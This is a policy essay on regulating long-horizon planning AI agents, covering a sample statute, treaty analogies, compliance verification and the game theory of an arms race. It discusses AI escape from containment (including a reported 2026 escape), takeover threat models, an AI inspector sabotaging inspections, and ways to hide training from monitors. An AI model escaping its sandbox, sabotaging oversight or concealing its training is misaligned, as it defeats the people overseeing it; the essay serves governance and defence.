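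> 5. At least 60 days before a training run of more than 10^24 operations, the developer must give the Authority the training code, objective, horizon and sources of data. The developer must report any change before making it.
> 6. No one may sell or publish a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or supply the computing power to train one, without the Authority's permission.
> 7. Anyone who retrains a model, or adds software that selects among its plans, has the duties of a developer.
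> 8. The Authority may lower these limits immediately. Only the legislature may raise them.
> 9. The Authority may license a covered agent if evidence other than its behaviour in tests shows that it will not resist human control.

The first paragraph follows a recommendation in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* that laws should state their purpose, so that judges can refer to it when the technology changes. The last paragraph reflects Cohen's view that governments should relax the ban once the science improves.

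### Two borderline systems

Suppose a developer trains a model on human text alone, using 2 × 10^25 operations, and a freight company licenses it. Every Monday, the company's software asks the model for 50 plans for the coming quarter, has it estimate the profit from each, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The software selects actions by their consequences, those consequences are months away, and the model exceeds the compute limit, so the freight company has built a covered agent even though it has never trained a model.

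If the company asked for only one plan each Monday and carried it out, the system would be legal. This seems arbitrary, since both versions run the business for months, but there is a reason for it. Choosing the best of n plans can shift behaviour away from the imitator by at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats. For 50 plans that is about 2.9, or 38 over the 13 Mondays in a quarter, well above the 20 nats that allowed the teacher in the Mixtral experiment to fall silent. With one plan the shift is zero. But the article would also ban choosing between two plans, for which the total over a quarter is at most 2.5 nats. A better version would limit the total amount of selection.

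The second system, which Cohen described to Kraus, is called Boxed Myopic AI. A reinforcement learner runs in episodes in a sealed room, perhaps talking with a person there. It tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward. Cohen thought people could build such a system, though it would be inconvenient for some uses.

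If an episode lasted 5,000 actions and the model were large enough, the article would ban this agent. The ban would be unnecessary if the room works as intended, because the agent has no incentive to take over the world outside. Exempting systems whose rewards depend only on events in a closed environment would fix this, but it would also exempt much of what the law is meant to cover, because developers train coding agents in closed environments and then sell them for use outside. The exemption would therefore have to require the agent to stay in the room for as long as it operates. It would also depend on the room being secure, and OpenAI's system got out of its testing environment in July 2026.

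### Chemical weapons: a list and a general ban

Drafters of international agreements have faced the same problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls for lessons on subjects such as adapting to rapid technological change. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a precise list of chemicals with a broad prohibition so that it can adapt to such change.

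The list has three schedules. The first contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and the third contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene for making plastics. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. Some entries cover whole families of molecules with a common structure, so changing a few atoms doesn't necessarily take a molecule off the list.

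The prohibition itself is much broader. Under the general-purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is not on any schedule because cities use it to clean water, but filling a bomb with it breaks the convention. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury in 2018, but they were already illegal as weapons. The member states added them to the first schedule in 2019.

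A rule on algorithms could copy this structure. A schedule would list the known ways of training long-horizon planners and specify what developers must report. A general clause would ban any dangerously capable long-term planner, whatever the training method. A developer who invented a new method might avoid the reporting duties for a while, but would still be subject to the ban. This is probably the best available answer to the drafting dilemma, and adding such a schedule would improve the illustrative article.

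The convention's test of purpose is harder to apply to AI. Sarin does not act on its own, so the test can focus on what its owner intends. Cohen fears a system that escapes from a well-meaning owner, so the general clause would have to concern the system's objective and horizon instead. Quantity is also a less useful guide. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most restricted chemicals for research or medicine without declaring them, but ten tonnes could not plausibly be for those uses. With software, one copy of a dangerous planner is enough to make any number of others.

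According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes but AI Companies Are Not Answering*, the institution behind the convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has 193 member states and published a report in March 2026 on how AI affects the convention. AI tools that help chemists find new molecules make any fixed list easier to evade, which makes the general ban more important.

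### The ozone layer: a list that can change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer with a list and no general ban. It first covered eight substances, five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons, and now covers nearly a hundred. It limits each group of ozone-depleting substances separately, and counts the substances within a group by the damage they do:

group total = Σ (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential).

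The scale assigns CFC-11, once a common refrigerant, an ozone-depleting potential of 1. Halons were used in fire extinguishers, and halon 1301 has a potential of 10 and halon 1211 a potential of 3. A tonne of halon 1301 therefore uses up as much of a country's halon allowance as about 3.3 tonnes of halon 1211.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can tighten the limits on listed substances through an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. They try to reach consensus first, but can pass an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. Adding a substance takes a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A treaty on planners could let its members lower the compute threshold by adjustment and require an amendment to change the definition. It could also start with a general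 convention and add detailed protocols later, as the ozone treaties did. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) considers a framework convention for AI that would combine a wide scope with specific obligations.

A closed list of algorithms would work badly, however, because a programmer can change a training method in an afternoon. CFC-11 has a fixed formula, and a manufacturer who wants a different coolant needs years of testing and often new equipment. Nor has anyone measured the equivalent of an ozone-depleting potential for a training method, so a treaty couldn't set a rate for exchanging a longer horizon for less compute.

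The exemptions are dangerous to copy because, if Cohen is right, a single planner, whether exempt or illegal, could cause the whole catastrophe. Governments allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after banning most other uses, because patients needed them and had no adequate alternative. A system that planned a decade of cancer research might pass the same test. But the harm from CFCs depends on the total released, so a small exemption or a small amount of cheating does little damage. When scientists noticed an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions in the 2010s, much of it from eastern China, the ozone layer could still recover.

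The protocol's success also depended on substitutes, which let people keep their refrigerators. Imitators and predictors might serve as substitutes for planners, to the extent that they can do the same work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Even a good substitute can bring new problems. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced many CFCs and spared the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to phase them down too. A rule that pushes developers towards imitators should therefore also require reviews of what the imitators do.

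### Uranium: a limit below the danger point

Boddy and Joseph compare their proposed ceilings on an AI system's agency with uranium enrichment thresholds. Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Most power-reactor fuel is 3% to 5% U-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched from 20%.

The agency draws the line at 20% rather than 90% partly because a state with a stock of 20% uranium has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Producing a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste contains 0.3% U-235. Enriching enough material for that kilogram to 5% takes about 137 of those units, and enriching it to 20% takes about 174.

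The lesson for AI is to set limits early enough that nobody can legally build a system that is one short step from a forbidden one. A large imitator may be the equivalent of partly enriched uranium, since a developer can train it further with long-horizon rewards. For Reflection AI's Beam, pre-training took at most about 37% of the chip time. By that measure, a developer who has an imitator has done a smaller share of the total work than a country that has reactor fuel. But a developer may need much less reinforcement learning to make a dangerous planner than to make a good product, and nobody knows how much less.

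Enrichment is also a physical quantity that any competent laboratory can measure, and a sample at 20% will still be at 20% next year. But the length of a horizon depends on how the law defines it, and a given amount of compute yields increasingly capable models. The IAEA plans its inspections around quantities of material, such as 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors can look for missing material, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

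## How compliance could be checked

Laboratories cannot measure a model's planning horizon from its weights the way they measure uranium enrichment, so a regulator applying a design-based rule has to find out how the developer trained the model. Premise 3 requires that regulators be able to find this out even when the developer does not want to disclose it.

The size of a training run is hard to hide. At typical efficiency, 10^25 operations would keep about 3,200 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months, in a building that draws several megawatts. The horizon, however, may be set by a single number in the code. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a discount factor of 0.9 makes a system look about 10 steps ahead, and 0.999 about 1,000. Systems with either discount factor could train on the same chips, for the same time, with the same electricity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*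 (Shavit, 2023) makes the general point that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four checks:

- The developer's account of each large computation is true.
- The models, data and code in that account obey the rules.
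- The declared data centres are not running anything else.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheat has to get past only one of these four checks, so the scheme is about as strong as the weakest of them. A compute limit needs all four too, but inspectors can check that a declared run obeys it by adding up operations. Under a design-based rule, they have to read the code and work out what training rewarded.

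### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a model can be trained across several small sites. Future chips could report their location by timing signals to servers around the world, once manufacturers had made them harder to tamper with.

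A register of chips shows how large a run the owner could carry out, but not a model's objective. It also makes "compute accounting" possible, in which the owner explains what the chips did and inspectors check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. This can expose some hidden designs. For example, the company that trained an imitator on its ten most profitable simulated businesses would have to explain the computing time it spent on the other 990.

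### Training records that an inspector can re-run

Shavit's scheme works in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records a short fingerprint of them.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and saved copies of the model along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
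4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces a transcript that leads to those weights, and a trusted computer re-runs parts of it.

If an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end.

Re-running a whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so inspectors would re-run a sample. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false. Re-running 60 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment, for 6% of the original computation. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 6%. The same calculation can also come out slightly differently on different hardware, so inspectors would have to allow small mismatches, which a developer might exploit.

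Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed further tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One relies on a model's tendency to fit the examples it has just seen slightly too closely, which helps an inspector tell whether the developer used the declared data at that point in training. Scher thinks such methods need more research before inspectors can rely on them (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

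Re-running training from its records reveals more about a system's design than any other technical method. According to Shavit, an inspector could establish facts such as the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning. The training transcript would also contain the discount factor and any code that calculated the reward.

Reinforcement learning makes the records harder to check because the learner produces its own attempts during training, whereas an imitator's training data exist before training starts. The score may also come from a human rater or a live website that nobody can replay. The developer would have to store every attempt, its score and the source of the score. If the developer also recorded the time of the latest event that influenced each score, an inspector could calculate the horizon directly.

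Re-running the training can prove that certain scores produced the model, but not where the scores came from. If a MONA overseer had secretly seen an action's results before approving it, the score's label would be false, but the transcript would look the same and re-running it would lead to the same weights.

### Telling reinforcement learning from ordinary use

A developer could also leave a run out of the records, so inspectors need some way to tell what a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without access to any code or data, partly because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as only processing it. Accuracy fell to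 between 43% and 87% when training was disguised in the hardest ways to detect, which were new to the software.

None of the listed training runs is reinforcement learning, which would probably be harder to recognise. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step of reinforcement learning into three phases: the model generates attempts, other models evaluate them, and the system updates the weights. In the first two phases, chips do the same kinds of work as when they serve customers. Gholipour (2026) adds in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the generating phase often runs on the same software as a commercial service.

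That phase also takes up most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it accounted for 91% of reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. When answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. An inspector who checked a chip at a random moment would therefore probably see activity much like a chatbot answering questions. Pretraining is easier to recognise because it updates the weights almost continuously.

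A monitor might be able to distinguish reinforcement learning from a commercial service. As Gholipour explains, a developer running reinforcement learning starts with a batch of tasks and often repeats them in later rounds, while customers' requests arrive unpredictably. The updated weights also have to reach the generating software after each training step, whereas a commercial service changes its weights far less often. A device that recorded traffic between chips might detect these transfers. But even a perfect detector of reinforcement learning would reveal little about the time horizon, since a simulated year can pass in seconds.

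The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's method come from the chip itself, so a state would have to trust that its rival had not altered them. Outside sensors avoid this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a probe on a chip's power supply identified training with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electrical signature of permitted work on one chip and treated anything else as suspicious. This method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It needs no examples of forbidden work, but it needs an honest recording of the permitted work. If the permitted work includes answering customers, the generating phase of reinforcement learning might well pass as permitted.

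A power meter on a whole data centre is less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in power use that large training runs produce as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of runs that nobody had tried to hide, though only in simulated data. It also flags other computing work with a similar rhythm.

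Power readings put only a loose limit on the amount of hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculated that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work as large as the chips' entire declared capacity. With the greatest access they considered, the limit fell to about 6% of that capacity. If that held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the site could still hide 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

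*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable boundary for governance. It is already unreliable for a design-based rule in the case of the freight company that built a planner from a licensed predictor. The company never trained anything, so its chips would show only ordinary use. Finding such a planner would require monitoring the questions and answers themselves, which Scher includes among his options. This monitoring would also expose every honest customer's business.

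### Asking the people who built it

Engineers usually know what they are rewarding a model for, so interviews and whistleblowers can reveal facts about its design that measuring power use cannot. Scher estimates that the people able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families.

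If 200 people know about a forbidden project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. Relying on insiders to report violations will therefore become less effective as AI systems take over programming and research, because a secret project will need fewer people. It also works less well in countries that punish informers severely. And an engineer who wrote one part of the reward code may not know where the scores came from.

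### Inspection without giving away secrets

A full training transcript contains the weights, data and methods, which are nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Governments similarly worry about exposing their military systems, and a sensor that one state installs in another's data centre could be used to spy. Several remedies would let inspectors check a claim without seeing the material behind it.

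The fingerprints in Shavit's scheme, for example, commit the developer to a particular set of weights without disclosing them. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the transcript on a small "trusted cluster". The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, while the developer's side controls what leaves the room. If only "pass" or "fail" may leave, each test reveals at most one bit. A thousand tests would reveal at most 1,000 bits, whereas a model with 400 billion eight-bit weights contains 3.2 trillion.

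Confidential Computing, a security feature in some AI chips, is meant to do the same job without a special building. Each side encrypts its material so that only a program both have approved can use it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. But a state can take as long as it likes to attack the chips in its own data centres, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing technology. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion.

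These remedies suit a compute limit better than a design-based rule. A fixed program can add up operations or look up a discount factor, but it cannot easily decide whether an overseer's approval depended on later results. A human expert could investigate, but would see the secrets. Scher proposes that an AI system read the code and report only violations. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the AI was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection. A government that fears deceptive AI would not want to use a long-term planner for this, though a pure predictor might be acceptable.

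Military sites are likely to be the hardest to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever demanded one. Nuclear arms control offers more encouraging precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and the host country's officials accompanied inspectors throughout. However, missiles are easier to count than training objectives, and inspectors could count them without learning how to build one.

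### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues combine the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. The layers cover computing that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months.

| Layer | What it could show about design | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data behind a model | Much more secure chips |
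| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared code | Devices both sides trust, and ways to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Whether the declared training produced the model and accounts for the work done | Trusted clusters and better tests for false records |
| Whistleblowers | What managers told staff to build | Safe channels and protection |
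| Interviews | What staff believe they built | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and their aims | Little that is new |

They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified and concluded that states could "eventually" verify compliance in all six ways. But they expected that determined states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of sealed monitoring processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. They thought most other methods would need years of research.

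Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, some of which he describes as preventive measures rather than verification in the usual sense. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work would be fairly simple to start, while monitoring how chips are used needs significant development. He too is uncertain how easy verification would be overall. His institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to frontier AI development, so he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

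Six independent layers, each with a 40% chance of catching a violation, would together have a 95% chance of catching it. But for a rule on horizons, the three technical layers are less independent than they seem, because all of them help establish which code ran. An inspector still has to judge what that code rewarded, so all three may fail together if the code is misleading.

### Cheaper training and published weights

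Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could monitor the world's AI chips for training runs of 10^25 operations, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But smaller runs take more inspections to catch. In five years, a run of 5.5 × 10^22 operations could be enough to produce the same ability, and catching it would take roughly 42,000 inspectors for the same chips.

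The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would deal with this by setting much lower limits. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval above 10^22, and allow no group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% efficiency, they would take about five years to reach the ban threshold but only 18 days to reach the approval threshold. Runs between the two thresholds could therefore escape notice, even if every larger group of chips were monitored.

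Someone might be able to break a design-based rule with much less computation than a full training run, by retraining a permitted imitator. If a developer has published the model's weights, the expensive and visible part of the work is already done. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 5 × 10^24 operations for gpt-oss-120b and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, both of which are free to download.

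Whether inspectors could detect the training of a dangerous planner depends on how much reinforcement learning it takes to make one. Reflection AI's Beam spent more chip time on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, and inspectors could find a reinforcement learning run of that size about as easily as they could find the pretraining. But 16 H100s could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, which is 2% of what it takes to train a model at the 10^25 limit. If that were enough to make a dangerous planner, no current proposal for monitoring chips would reliably detect the training.

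Research into better training methods often needs little computing power. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors could watch for new methods when a developer uses them on a large monitored cluster, but probably not when somebody invents them.

### Which rules an inspector could enforce

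A national regulator could check some design rules now. It can demand a company's training code, reward sources and data, station its own staff in the company's offices, and prosecute the company for lying. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Enforcing a duty to declare the objective and horizon of every large training run, or a ban on long-horizon rewards in declared runs, would require expert staff but no new kind of chip. Honest companies would mostly comply, and a company that hid a violation would need its engineers to keep it secret.

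If rival states gave inspectors physical access, the inspectors could already count chips and estimate the largest training run a site could carry out. To enforce a limit on horizons, they would also need trusted clusters, a way to re-run reinforcement learning records, and proof of where the scores came from. To find undeclared reinforcement learning, they would need monitors that researchers had tested on it. These additional measures look possible, but none is ready for use against a determined government.

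Inspectors would largely have to trust developers to follow rules on small amounts of retraining, on planning software built around a permitted predictor, and on what an overseer knew when approving an action. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could reveal some violations. Premise 3 is therefore fairly strong for a company under a capable regulator but weak for a hostile state.

A cruder rule would be easier to check. If lawmakers banned all reinforcement learning above a certain amount of compute, inspectors would not have to establish the horizon, much as the 20% line for uranium means they don't have to establish what a state intends to do with it. But the ban would also cover large models trained with MONA and most of today's chatbots, which would sacrifice much of the economic value that Cohen wanted to keep.

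## Whether competing states would agree

Inspectors can count chips or re-run training records in another country only if its government lets them in. Under premise 5, states that understood the danger would not race to build the forbidden systems. Aaron Bell put it to Cohen at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the rules would have to be global, and that even then there would be no guarantee that anyone would follow them.

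Cohen replied that the game theory "isn't that complicated" if countries share an understanding of the risks. He asked the members to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually kills everyone when pressed. If everyone understands that, "there is no space race for it". A state loses nothing by leaving such a button alone, so it doesn't need to trust its rivals or be generous to them.

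But the button is certain to kill, and nobody knows that a long-term planning agent would. Cohen accepts that some of these agents could in theory be harmless. A government deciding whether to build one therefore has to weigh the chance that it brings dominance against the chance that it kills everyone.

### A race between two states

Suppose that two states can each race or halt. Dominance is worth 10 to the state that gets it and −10 to the other. A shared halt is worth 0 to both, and a catastrophe −100 to both. Whoever wins the race causes a catastrophe with probability p, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. A state that races alone can then expect 10 × (1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Its full set of expected results is:

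| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | 0 | −10 − 90p |
| **State races** | 10 − 110p | −100p |

If the rival halts, racing is the better choice only when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. If the rival races, racing is better at any p below 1, because a state that halts alone gives up its chance of winning while the rival can still cause the catastrophe.

Below 1/11, the states therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which each races whatever the other does, even though both would do better to halt together. At p = 5%, each expects to lose 5 if both race. Above 1/11, a shared halt is stable because neither state gains by breaking it, but the race is stable too. At p = 20%, each state expects to lose 20 if both race, but a state that stopped alone would expect to lose 28. Cohen's button is the case where p = 1 and racing never gains anything.

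Shared belief in the danger is thus necessary in this model, but it is not enough, because each state must also expect the other to hold back. If q is the probability that the rival halts, a state does better to halt when

q > (1 − p)/(10p).

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | −1 | 90% |
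| 20% | −12 | 40% |
| 33% | −27 | 20% |
| 50% | −45 | 10% |

The more dangerous a technology seems, the less states need to trust each other to reach an agreement. This helps explain how the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements. Lennart Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Osborne also took some hope from nuclear weapons when he answered Bell. But he was talking about their use, which states have avoided since 1945 while building tens of thousands of them, whereas Cohen wants states never to build the dangerous system.

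The payoffs are only illustrative, and changing them moves the dividing line a long way. If a catastrophe counted as −1,000, a state would stop gaining from racing alone at a p of about 1%. A broader ban would raise the line. If the halt covered all new AI and lowered each state's payoff by 5 through lost growth, a state would be tempted to break it at any p below 13.6%. To the extent that premise 4 is true, Cohen's proposal reduces this loss and makes the halt easier to sustain by keeping the safer designs legal.

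Penalties can also make up for a lack of fear. At p = 5%, a state that secretly races while its rival halts expects to gain 4.5. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it in time, and it lost 5 when caught, the expected value of cheating would be 0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.25, so the halt could hold.

### Disagreement about the danger

Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of 1/11. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task, 38% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. Yoshua Bengio said 20% that year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. These figures don't measure exactly what p does, but they suggest that two well-informed governments could honestly disagree about whether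 racing makes sense.

When two states disagree about the risk, the less worried one decides the outcome for both. If one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and the other at 5%, the second will race, and the first, knowing this, will race too. Each state may also think it is more careful than its rival. If each believes that its own project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance, both will race, because each will think that its own project makes a catastrophe less likely.

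Dramatic evidence could make the estimates converge, but it hasn't yet. In September 2026, after OpenAI's system escaped into Hugging Face's computers that summer, a scientific panel backed by the United Nations warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

### A leader and a follower

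The model assumes equal rivals, who both prefer a shared halt to a race if racing carries any risk of disaster. The United States and China are not equal. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both race. Its expected payoff from racing is then 6 − 106p, where p is the probability of disaster, so it prefers racing to a shared halt if p is below about 5.7%. The follower always prefers the halt.

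In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Faran Mahmood (2026) reports estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and that China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States. Some American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, partly by closing loopholes in export controls. China might then accept a deal for fear of a worse one later.

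This could well make China more interested, but it would make the United States less interested. If the leader's chance of winning rose from 80% to 95%, it would prefer the race to a halt at any p below about 8.3%. The plan also depends on nobody building a dangerous planner during the extra two years.

Mahmood adds that past arms control between two powers worked only when they were already equal or when one had concluded it could not win. This is a useful warning about treaties that ask a leader to give up its advantage, but the second condition could cover many unequal agreements. In 1922, for example, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, although it gave notice to leave that treaty in the 1930s. Those agreements also concerned weapons that favoured whoever had more of them. If Cohen is right, the leader in AI would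 instead risk being the first to lose control of it, so a treaty would not require it to give up a real advantage.

### Armies, secrets and companies

Osborne told the committee that AI was "literally" the subject of an arms race because armed forces can use it to control drones and interpret satellite images. These military uses make winning the race more valuable. If dominance were worth 50 and being dominated −50, a state would race alone at any p below one in three. Armies also have an obvious use for a system that plans far ahead, since much of their work is planning supplies and campaigns. Exempting military projects would make an agreement much easier to sign, but it would leave out some of the organisations most likely to want the forbidden system.

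Distrust is a bigger problem for a design-based rule than for a limit on computing power. A state that puts p at 10% needs to be 90% confident that its rival is complying, and no method of checking planning horizons comes close to providing that confidence against a determined government. Chip counts and power readings could come closer for very large training runs. A state that puts p at 50% could accept much weaker inspections.

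A follower may also suspect that the standard exists to protect the leader's companies. If a treaty stopped everyone from training stronger models but let them keep using their existing ones, the companies with the best models would keep their customers and face no new competitors. The same suspicion arises within countries. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a big established company calls for safety rules, a government should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Mahmood suspects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for internal controls and outside audits, could become a "convenient cover" for laboratories that want to cut unprofitable spending.

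Cohen's rule is less open to this charge than a freeze on all large models, because a newcomer could still train a large imitator and the leaders would lose their own best planners. But the leaders would also help set the capability threshold, and they would prefer it just above the level of the products they already sell.

### The case against any treaty

Opponents of a treaty generally want to avoid a reckless race too, but many of them think the most likely disaster is an authoritarian government having the strongest AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that nuclear arms control could be stable because a few hidden missiles would not overturn the balance between two large arsenals. With superintelligence, he thought, a lead of months could be decisive, so countries would be overwhelmingly tempted to break out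 of an agreement. He wanted the democracies to build a clear lead, use part of it to make their systems safe, and, from a position of strength, offer other countries a share of the benefits.

The Trump administration's objection is partly about sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. A year later, after agreeing with Xi Jinping on a channel for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times article.

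Others are more worried about the harm a treaty would do and about who would run it. If AI can speed up medical research, people will die of diseases that faster research would have cured. Engineers usually learn how to make a technology safe by building it and watching it fail. And an agency that can track every large group of chips, question researchers and forbid lines of inquiry would itself be a dangerous concentration of power, and hard to abolish once governments relied on it.

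Aschenbrenner's point about cheating is the most serious of these objections to Cohen's proposal, because a forbidden planning horizon is easy to hide. But Aschenbrenner's alternative assumes that the leading country will slow down when it needs to and will know how to make its system safe. If nobody knows how, it matters little which country wins, because an American system would do the same harm as a Chinese one. The lost medical benefits are a strong objection to a total halt, but a weaker one to a rule that leaves narrow tools and predictors legal. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers in their draft treaty, but reply that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

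### The fullest draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues spells out how an agreement would work in more detail than any other, with articles, definitions and commentary. It is built around the United States and China, which would start as the only members of an Executive Council that could act only when both agreed. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the system day to day. Other countries would join the agreement as ordinary members, and some might later join the council.

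The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

Before a run in the middle range, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, and inspectors from either country could refuse permission. People could keep using the AI systems they already had. The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the upper limit. The ban would apply well below the mid-2025 frontier, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by then.

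Scher and colleagues use computing power, which is easy to measure, as a stand-in for what a system can do. They see the danger as broader than Cohen does, so they don't single out planners. In their view, deep learning as now practised tends to produce agents with goals that nobody chose and that developers can't see or edit. They also worry that a treaty confined to one technique would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by another.

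A limit on the scale of training loses its effect if methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a system as capable as one trained at the limit of 10^24 operations would need fewer than 10^22 after about four years and two months, and could then be trained without approval. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop in the computation needed. The transformer, the network structure behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about 7.2.

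The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose systems, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It would leave research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, unrestricted. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but that they see no alternative here. These restrictions are a serious drawback, and Cohen's rule would mostly avoid them.

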